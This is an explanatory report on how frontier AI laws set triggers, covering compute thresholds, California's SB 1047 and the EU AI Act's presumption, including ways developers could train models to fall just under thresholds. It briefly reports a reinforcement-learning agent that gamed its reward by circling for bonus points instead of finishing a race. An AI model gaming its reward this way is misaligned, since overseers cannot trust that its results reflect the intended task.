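# Bright-line triggers and official discretion in frontier AI law

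## What a legal trigger is, and how rules differ from standards

A law against dangerous driving can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or it can tell people to drive safely. An officer with a radar gun can apply the limit in seconds, and drivers can check their speedometers to see whether they are complying. To apply "drive safely", somebody has to assess the rain, the traffic, the tyres and the state of the driver, and two honest people may disagree. But the limit misjudges some drivers, since some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used this comparison in 1991, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies it to laws on new technology.

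Governments face the same choice with frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 the US government, the European Union, California and New York have each issued laws or orders about them, out of concern that a very capable model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Companies need to know when such a law begins to apply to them, and officials need to know when the government may intervene. A law's *trigger* is the fact or finding that makes a legal duty or power begin. Companies may find ways to stay just short of a trigger, changes in technology may make it outdated, or it may require proof that nobody can gather in time.

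A *bright-line rule* is a legal test whose content lawmakers fix in advance, so applying it takes little judgement. A *standard*, such as "reasonable care", gets its content only when somebody applies it to a case. A *proxy* is something measurable that a law uses in place of the danger it targets, as a speed limit uses speed. In frontier AI law the usual proxy is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. American laws usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

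Few laws are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes the two as ends of a spectrum along which laws can move in either direction. A speed limit becomes more like a standard if judges keep excusing drivers who had a good reason to hurry. A standard can also become more like a rule. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, one court holds that a flat without heating fails the test, and later courts treat that decision as settled. There is now a rule that flats must have heating, though courts still have to decide what else "habitable" requires. Lists of factors fall between rules and standards because they specify what a judge should consider but not how much weight each factor carries. Standards in frontier AI law have had little time to become more rule-like through court decisions.

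### Coverage, duties and intervention

A trigger can determine whom a law covers. It can also start a duty for companies already covered, such as reporting an accident to a state office, or allow the government to intervene, for example by suspending a model.

Laws aimed at frontier models typically define their coverage with a number and describe in words what triggers duties and intervention. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models count as frontier models, but requires incidents to be reported when they fit a written description. A company wants to know whether the law will cover a model before it spends the money, and a compute threshold allows this because the company can estimate training compute in advance. Nobody can predict what an accident will look like, so the law describes reportable incidents in words.

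So a statute can have a precise trigger but impose duties that depend on judgement, and calling the whole law "bright-line" or "discretionary" hides which part requires that judgement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, another article from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends roughly this structure, with compute serving as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" before tests and expert judgement.

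### What each form costs

The best-known economic account of the choice comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, starts from the observation that rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court or official who judges them later. A rule is therefore the cheaper form when

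(number of uses) × (saving per use) > extra cost of drafting the rule.

A "use" of a law here includes every time a company asks its lawyers what the law requires, so a law can have thousands of uses but hardly any court cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precise rule for which models a law covers costs $2 million more to draft than a vague standard, in hearings, engineers' time and argument. Each time a company applies the test, it spends $50,000 on legal advice under the standard and $5,000 under the rule. The rule saves $45,000 per use, so it recovers its extra drafting cost by the 45th use. If companies face the question 400 times over the life of the law, the rule saves $18 million in legal advice for the extra $2 million spent on drafting.

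Suppose three disasters will happen over the life of the law, and nobody knows what kind they will be. To cover them with rules, the drafters have to imagine the possible kinds and write a test for each, and ten tests at $2 million each cost $20 million. Applying a rule during a disaster costs perhaps $50,000, while working out what a standard means costs $500,000, so the rules save $450,000 per disaster, or only $1.35 million in total. The rules therefore cost far more than they save, and one of the disasters may be of a kind that none of the ten tests covers. Korobkin also concludes that standards generally do better where disputes are rare and varied, and where the right answer changes over time. A safety device that was too expensive to require last year may be cheap this year, and a standard of "cost-justified precautions" can then require it without an amendment.

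A need for speed can reverse the result. Korobkin describes the costs of a rule as front-loaded and those of a standard as back-loaded. This timing matters little in ordinary accident law, but in an emergency officials must decide what the standard means while the dangerous model is still running. Suppose that officials need 20 days longer to establish that a standard applies than that a rule does, and that each day of delay carries an expected harm of $500,000. Each use of a rule then saves an additional $10 million. Even if disasters are no more frequent than before, three uses now save $31.35 million, which exceeds the $20 million cost of drafting the rule.

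The reversal holds only if the drafters foresaw the disaster. If the eleventh kind occurs, an official who has only rules to apply has no power to act. The arithmetic also leaves out errors of judgement, which Korobkin gives reasons to expect under standards. In experiments, people who played the plaintiff in a lawsuit thought the facts favoured the plaintiff, while people who played the defendant thought the same facts favoured the defendant. An AI developer judging whether its own precautions are "reasonable" will probably lean in its own favour too. After an accident the bias runs against the developer, because people who know that something happened overestimate how predictable it was. Under a standard, companies may therefore be restrained too little before an accident and punished too readily after one.

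### Who must prove what

A legislature can make a standard faster to apply, without turning it into a rule, by changing what an official has to prove. The *burden of proof*, or evidentiary burden, determines which side must prove a point and how strongly. In most American civil cases, the required level of proof is "more likely than not". "Clear and convincing" evidence is harder to meet, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is easier. The level matters less for a bright-line rule, where there may be only one fact to prove and a record that proves it. For a standard such as "poses a serious risk to public safety", the level can decide the case, because the evidence about a new model's dangers will rarely be conclusive in the first week.

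A *presumption* is a conclusion that the law draws from a proved fact unless somebody rebuts it. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. Once the family proves the absence, anyone who believes the person is alive has to produce evidence. The burden of uncertainty therefore falls on the party who must rebut the presumption. A presumption gives a law some of the speed of a rule while still allowing exceptions for unusual cases. The EU AI Act uses a compute figure in this way.

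A court may later review the official's decision. Under *deferential review*, the judge upholds the decision if it was reasonable on the evidence available, even if the judge would have decided otherwise. Under *de novo* review, the judge decides the question again from the start, and so could strike down an order that the same judge would have upheld under deferential review on the same evidence.

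In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the rule that federal courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. A statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the judges would choose the better reading themselves, and the department's view would count only as far as it persuaded them. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, so judges can still defer to an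 agency's findings of fact, such as a finding that a model did a certain thing in a test.

All these choices matter most for an *emergency order*, a government order that suspends or restricts a model before the ordinary process is complete. An official who may act on reasonable grounds and defend the decision later under deferential review can move quickly even under a vague standard. If the official is wrong, the company bears the harm.

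### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

Any rule built on a proxy will miss its purpose in some cases. It is *over-inclusive* where it covers harmless conduct and *under-inclusive* where it permits harmful conduct. A compute threshold is over-inclusive for a large, harmless model and under-inclusive for a small, dangerous one. Some misses are acceptable for the sake of clarity, as with the speed limit. Korobkin gives a worse example, a rule against noise above 100 decibels at night. A selfish neighbour could legally play a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep. The rule may even make things worse by encouraging people to go up to the permitted maximum.

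*The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines *governance misspecification* as what occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the race.

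Some legal proxies are faulty from the day the law passes. In 2011 Nevada enacted the first American statute on driverless cars, which defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the definition and write another. Other proxies fail because somebody has a reason to get around them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to rely on a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was not "in orbit" under the treaty's wording. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its products to fall outside the restriction and kept selling them there. The department closed that gap a year later.

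The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American control on supercomputer exports, which relied on a proxy that became outdated. In 1991 the government counted any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second as a supercomputer. Ordinary machines kept catching up, so officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996 and to 12,300 million in 1999, and then three times in 2000 alone, ending at 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. But the metric stayed in force until 2006.

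These cases show how proxies fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often, because the article selects its cases and does not compare new technologies with other fields of law. They also do not show that triggers written in words are safer than numerical ones. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, covers an employee who checks social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors brought cases on similar readings before the courts narrowed the phrase. A written description of an "incident" in an AI law can be too broad in the same way.

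Several proposals aim to limit the damage. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, stating the law's purpose clearly in its text, and reviewing the law often and updating it quickly. It also notes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality, and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) goes further, recommending that regulation target uses and their effects and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, would keep rules but let officials and citizens soften them, which brings back some of the judgement that the rules were meant to remove. More recently, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggested designing oversight to detect when its own measures are losing accuracy. That would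 have helped with the supercomputer metric, whose problems were visible years before it was dropped.

### Defining "frontier model"

A legislature that wants to single out frontier models can use criteria other than compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reviews the possible criteria, and in general, the more closely a criterion tracks the actual danger, the harder it is to measure.

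Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and it is difficult to manipulate. But compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A definition based on capabilities removes one of these proxies and holds up better as training methods improve. However, tests of broad abilities are hard to build, and a developer generally cannot run them until the model exists, which is too late for a law about how to train it. A definition based directly on risk could leave out a model that is powerful and demonstrably harmless, and it depends on the least mature measurements of the three.

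The article adds a less familiar option, which is to define the category by how little anyone knows about a model. Similarly, under US chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and anything missing from the list counts as new and needs permission. A frontier model would leave the category once regulators understood it, though someone would still have to decide when that was. The number of users and the setting in which people use the model can supplement any of these tests, but they are too weak as indicators of danger to use alone.

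President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 combined a standard with a rule. The standard described the models of concern as those with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The rule set the threshold for reporting at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump later revoked the order.

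Who may change the definition matters as much as what it contains. A definition in a statute is hard to challenge in court and slow to amend. An agency can move faster, but the usual American procedure requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. It may skip these steps for "good cause". Since *Loper Bright*, an agency's definition is also easier to challenge unless Congress has explicitly told the agency to define the term. Without that instruction, the agency can argue that the statute implies one, but a court may disagree. Even explicit permission may not be enough. Suppose an agency has used a compute threshold for ten years, and then a new kind of model reaches the same abilities with very little compute. If the agency switches to a test of capabilities, a court could strike the change down under the *major questions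 doctrine*, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency action of great economic or political significance. Permission to adjust a number might not clearly include permission to replace it with a judgement about capabilities.

### Counting training compute

For the language models that these laws mostly concern, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

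Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six arises because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens uses about 1.05 × 10^26 operations (six times the parameters times the tokens), just over the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer cuts the training data by a seventh, to 30 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9 × 10^25 and the model is below the threshold. Few people would expect that model to be much less capable or much safer. Compute is hard to falsify, but a developer can easily stay under the threshold by training on somewhat less data.

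The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models to training compute. It describes compute as typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples (quoted in Sayssa, 2025, *Training compute*). One of its worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The Commission puts that model's compute at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula.

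A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a summary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, lists both methods, tracking chip use and calculating from the model's design. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and used 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. Chips never run at their full rated speed in training, so the developer has to estimate how close they came. That estimate can matter near the threshold, since a run that comes to 1.05 × 10^26 operations if the chips worked at 50 per cent of their rated speed comes to only 8.4 × 10^25 at 40 per cent.

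The larger uncertainty is which computation to include in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard when it was published. Published estimates usually count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU AI Act counts more, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If the developer of the 30-trillion-token model uses a further 1.2 × 10^25 operations on those activities, the total rises from 9 × 10^25 under the narrower count to 1.02 × 10^26 under the wider one, which is enough to cross a legal threshold of 10^26.

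## California's SB 1047: a compute threshold in front of a duty of care

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no company had to comply with it and no court interpreted it. But the text is detailed, and both supporters and critics of compute thresholds have used it as their example.

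The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, applied to "covered models". A new model was covered only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and required computation that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, treats these conditions as alternatives, which the final text does not support. A separate test for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, applied only if the original model was already covered.

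| Test | Figure in the bill | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a new model | More than 10^26 operations | Government Operations Agency, by 1 January 2027 and every year after |
| Cost of that compute | More than $100 million | Only the legislature, apart from yearly inflation adjustments from 2026 |
| Compute to fine-tune a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Government Operations Agency, on the same timetable |
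| Cost of that fine-tuning | More than $10 million | Only the legislature, apart from the same inflation adjustments |

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the agency's new figures. If the agency missed the 2027 deadline, the original figures stayed in force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (June 2024) explains why the compute figures had to be adjustable. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, or models at 10^26 might prove harmless and create too much pointless work for the regulator. The dollar figures were fixed to reassure small developers. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, stresses that no agency could change the $10 million figure, so people who adapted open models on a smaller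 budget would never acquire duties.

Because the cost threshold was fixed at $100 million, a model could pass the bill's compute test and still fail its cost test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which they call rather optimistic. At that rate $100 million buys about 1.43 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have passed only the compute test. The gap depends on the assumed chip speed. At 490 trillion operations per second, the rate in the European Commission's example, the same hourly price gives about $102 million for 10^26 operations, and the two tests nearly coincide. The bill let the developer estimate the cost and required only that it do so "reasonably".

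On either estimate, the agency could have raised the real threshold but could hardly have lowered it. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be good at helping people make biological weapons. The agency could have cut the compute figure to match, but the model would have stayed outside the law because it would have cost only $35 million to $51 million. The committee's analysis acknowledges that the legislature might have to act if compute became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the amount of compute needed to reach the law's cost threshold would have risen quickly.

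### The duties behind the threshold

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take "reasonable care" to prevent one. The developer could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included similar damage by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime, and other harms of comparable severity.

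So the bill combined a fairly precise test of coverage with very open duties. The August amendments made one of these duties easier to meet by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Developers would then have answered only for their own conduct instead of vouching for the model, so a developer could release a model that later proved dangerous without having broken that duty. The bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive". One was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This comparison would have raised the standard as the industry improved, but it would also have given a careless company some defense if its competitors were careless too.

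The state's Attorney General could sue for civil penalties, mainly where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

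The bill gave no official the power to order a model suspended. In an emergency, the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction, and Calvin describes the bar for one under California law as "high but reachable". The bill did not set a burden of proof, so presumably the ordinary civil one would have applied. Proving that a model had crossed 10^26 operations would have been easy, but it would have established only that the duties applied. The state would still have had to show an unreasonable risk, probably from contested test results, while the model kept running.

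### The veto

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill selected models. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

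Good evidence supports the point about smaller models. The research group Epoch AI tracks how long it takes for the abilities of the best models to reach models that run on a personal computer. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore cover a dangerous ability when it first appeared, but not after it spread to smaller models.

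The complaint about basic functions is weaker. Developers would have had to prevent critical harm, so a large model that only summarised emails would have needed few safeguards. It would still have needed a protocol and an annual audit, which is a real burden for a harmless product.

Newsom wanted regulation to be based on a system's "actual risks", but he did not explain in his veto message how a regulator would know which of the many thousands of models to examine.

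### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend using compute to make that selection. More training compute tends to reduce a model's *loss*, its error at predicting data, and lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, but the links are loose enough that they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is still practical because developers can estimate it in advance, which lets the government require precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, before training starts. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because anyone who crosses it has spent tens of millions of dollars.

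A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without learning how the customer's model works, which makes outside checks possible. SB 1047 relied on this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model and to assess whether they intended to train one. The bill covered clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, the smallest of these would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower, so a customer would have to take over the whole cluster for weeks, which an operator would find hard to overlook.

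Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to the veto, proposes that governments use compute to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities, and impose restrictions only on the basis of the tests. It argues that testing every model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that the cost would fall hardest on startups. Heim and Koessler largely agree. They think a crude proxy should trigger only cheap or provisional duties, and that regulators should be able to lift precautions that prove unnecessary.

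SB 1047 did not fully follow that advice. An earlier version had a "limited duty exemption" for models without hazardous abilities, but developers had to claim it before training, when there was nothing to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The committee could have moved the exemption to a later stage but instead removed it, reasoning that the bill assumed models above the threshold were risky. The developer of a large model that passed every safety test would therefore still have faced audits and paperwork until the agency raised the compute threshold.

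### Falling below the line without trying

Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game because, with a given design and training method, a developer who uses less of it gets a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. They treat improvements in training methods as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion.

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks this ordinary progress is the main problem. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that compute is a cost, and that companies try to cut their costs with or without a legal reason. Companies generally want to grow, which counteracts the incentive to stay small under a law with stricter rules for larger firms. A compute threshold instead rewards them for reducing compute, which they were already doing. A model can therefore end up below the line even if nobody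 at the company was thinking about the law, and a clause against deliberate evasion would not cover it.

One of Ball's examples is a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily use proportionally less compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, and small models often train on a great deal of it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is a better example. Each earlier GPT model had been far larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that the same trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 operations. Instead, it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on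 *post-training*, the stages that follow a model's first long training run. Epoch expected the pattern to reverse with the next flagship model, and thought that GPT-5 had probably used more compute in total than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Ball sees two possible outcomes for any compute threshold. If the government keeps raising it, the law covers only a few giant companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If the government leaves it alone, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under the law. SB 1047's cost test would have largely prevented the second outcome, since a startup spending $20 million would have stayed exempt no matter how many operations that bought. But the test would also have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper, pushing the bill towards the first outcome without anyone having to decide that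 the higher threshold was safe.

### Four routes under the line

An early version of SB 1047 exempted "derivative" models from most duties and defined them to include exact copies. The committee noticed that a developer could deliberately game this exemption by training a model, copying it to different hardware and claiming the exemption for the copy. The final bill made developers responsible for the derivatives they controlled.

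The fix left a smaller gap, because the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A court would probably have avoided this result, because such a copy is still a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, look at a more general problem. They describe four ways to get a model with the abilities of one above a threshold while staying below it:

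- **Fine-tuning.** The developer trains a model to just below the threshold and then gives it a large amount of further general training.
- **Model reuse.** A new model learns from an existing one. In the most familiar form, *distillation*, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.
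- **Model expansion.** The developer adds untrained parts to a smaller trained model and continues from there, which saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute.
- **Inference.** This is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute.

Suppose a developer wants the abilities that would normally take 1.5 × 10^26 operations of training. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million per 10^26 operations, a single training run costs $105 million, and SB 1047 covers the model. The developer could instead train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations for $63 million, then fine-tune it on general data with another 6 × 10^25 for $42 million. The total computation and cost are the same, but the bill does not cover the initial model because it is below 10^26 operations. The fine-tuning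 is twice the bill's compute figure for fine-tuning and four times its cost figure, but the fine-tuning clause applies only when the starting model is already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that such a model would have escaped the bill. A court might have added the two stages together, since the bill left "trained" undefined, but the separate clause for fine-tuning suggests that the legislature did not intend this.

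Expansion would also have taken the run outside the bill's coverage. A saving of only 20 per cent brings the run down to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $84 million, which is above the compute threshold but below the cost threshold, and the bill covered only runs that exceeded both. With a saving of 76 per cent, the run uses 3.6 × 10^25 operations and falls below both thresholds.

Distillation is more complicated. A student trained with a tenth of the compute would use 1.5 × 10^25 operations and cost about $10.5 million, well below both figures. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the bill's derivative category could have included reused models when the original was covered. That seems doubtful for distillation, because the category was limited to copies, and a student that learns from a teacher's outputs is not a copy. Pistillo and Villalobos also worry about a developer who trains a teacher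 above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. SB 1047 would still have applied to that teacher, because its duties began before training, whether or not the developer planned a release. Using the teacher to generate training data for another model is also arguably a use beyond "training or reasonable evaluation" of the teacher, so the developer would have had to complete the pre-release safety assessment first. If the teacher was also below the threshold, the bill covered neither model. New York later addressed distillation in a separate clause.

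SB 1047 did not count the computation used for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that relying on heavy inference would be popular, since a model that needs hundreds of times more computation per answer is expensive to offer to millions of customers. That is less reassuring for the harms SB 1047 targeted, because someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

These estimates of savings are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings, and the distillation examples involve models far smaller than today's frontier. In one of their comparisons, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5 rather than ten. But even the modest estimates matter, because a developer aiming for 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs to save only a third to get below the compute threshold.

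### Closing the routes

For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra compute once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training. They chose that figure because, according to a well-known study of how models improve with scale, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in loss is about 1 per cent, so they look for an improvement of 2 per cent, which takes

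0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or about 14.4 per cent more compute. In the worked example the fine-tuning is 67 per cent of the original training, so this rule would have counted it and covered the model.

Heim and Koessler would count only the first long training run. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually made up about 1 per cent of the total compute, and that measuring it again for every modified version would be a heavy burden. The burden is still a fair objection, but judging by GPT-5, leaving out later training has become riskier. The committee's analysis cites OpenAI's report that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, a minute fraction of the original data. A 15 per cent rule may detect new general abilities, but somebody could make a safe model unsafe with far less training, and neither proposal addresses that.

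For the other routes, Pistillo and Villalobos would apply lower thresholds to reused and expanded models and count unusually heavy inference toward the compute total. A regulator would then have to know how the developer built the model, which a cloud company's usage records do not show. The threshold would be harder to evade, but outsiders would also find it harder to check whether a model had crossed it, and ease of checking was one of the main reasons for using compute.

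Until June 2024, SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. A fine-tuned, distilled or expanded model would have met that test if it performed well enough, however little compute it used. Critics feared that the clause would gradually draw in smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replaced it with the $100 million test. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this change "severely weakens" the bill. The old clause would have had problems too. Developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and Heim and Koessler warn that a developer can lower a model's benchmark score without making it much less capable. But the clause would have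 covered many models that the final bill missed.

### How imperfect a filter can be

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that an initial filter can be imperfect if further tests follow it. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, call compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommend combining it with capability evaluations, exemptions and several alternative definitions. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, since later tests can exempt them, but it does not address Newsom's complaint about dangerous models below the threshold. SB 1047's duty of care, audits and incident reports applied only to covered models and their derivatives, so a model the filter missed would not face any later tests. To cover such a model, a law needs another trigger, such as a capability test that applies regardless of compute.

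SB 1047 offered very little protection against dangerous models below its compute threshold. It left other laws in place, so a victim could still have sued the developer of a small model under ordinary accident law. It also protected employees of covered developers who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, expressly including models below the threshold. The Attorney General could have learned of a dangerous small model from such a report, but the bill gave the office no power to make the developer fix it.

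After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on next steps. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. According to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025), the group found training compute may be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to regulate. It cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, such as the number of employees, because these could miss important companies. SB 53, which California later enacted, kept the figure of 10^26 operations, dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold, and reserved its heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

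## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption that can be moved or rebutted

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses its compute threshold as a presumption. Unlike SB 1047, it lets developers contest that presumption if a large model proves harmless, and it lets officials regulate a dangerous model below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also change the threshold. It enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office.

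The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission uses a separate and much lower figure to identify them. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This figure is only an indication, and the guidelines do not bind developers. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the figure but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing.

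Developers of general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

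### From a number to a classification

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model has systemic risk under *Article 51* if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers would find this test hard to apply on its own, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

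The compute threshold therefore serves as evidence of the capabilities rather than defining them. A model trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations also meets the definition if it matches the best in the world, and on the wording of the Act its developer has the same duties. But Article 51 names no benchmark or passing score, so the developer would have to compare its model with its competitors' to know whether it meets the definition.

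*Article 52*, also published by the European Commission, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they may have to notify the Commission long before the model exists. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, advises developers to estimate total training compute before starting a large run and to notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold.

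When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the classification stands. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that the developer bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations has an easier case than one whose model used 10^26.

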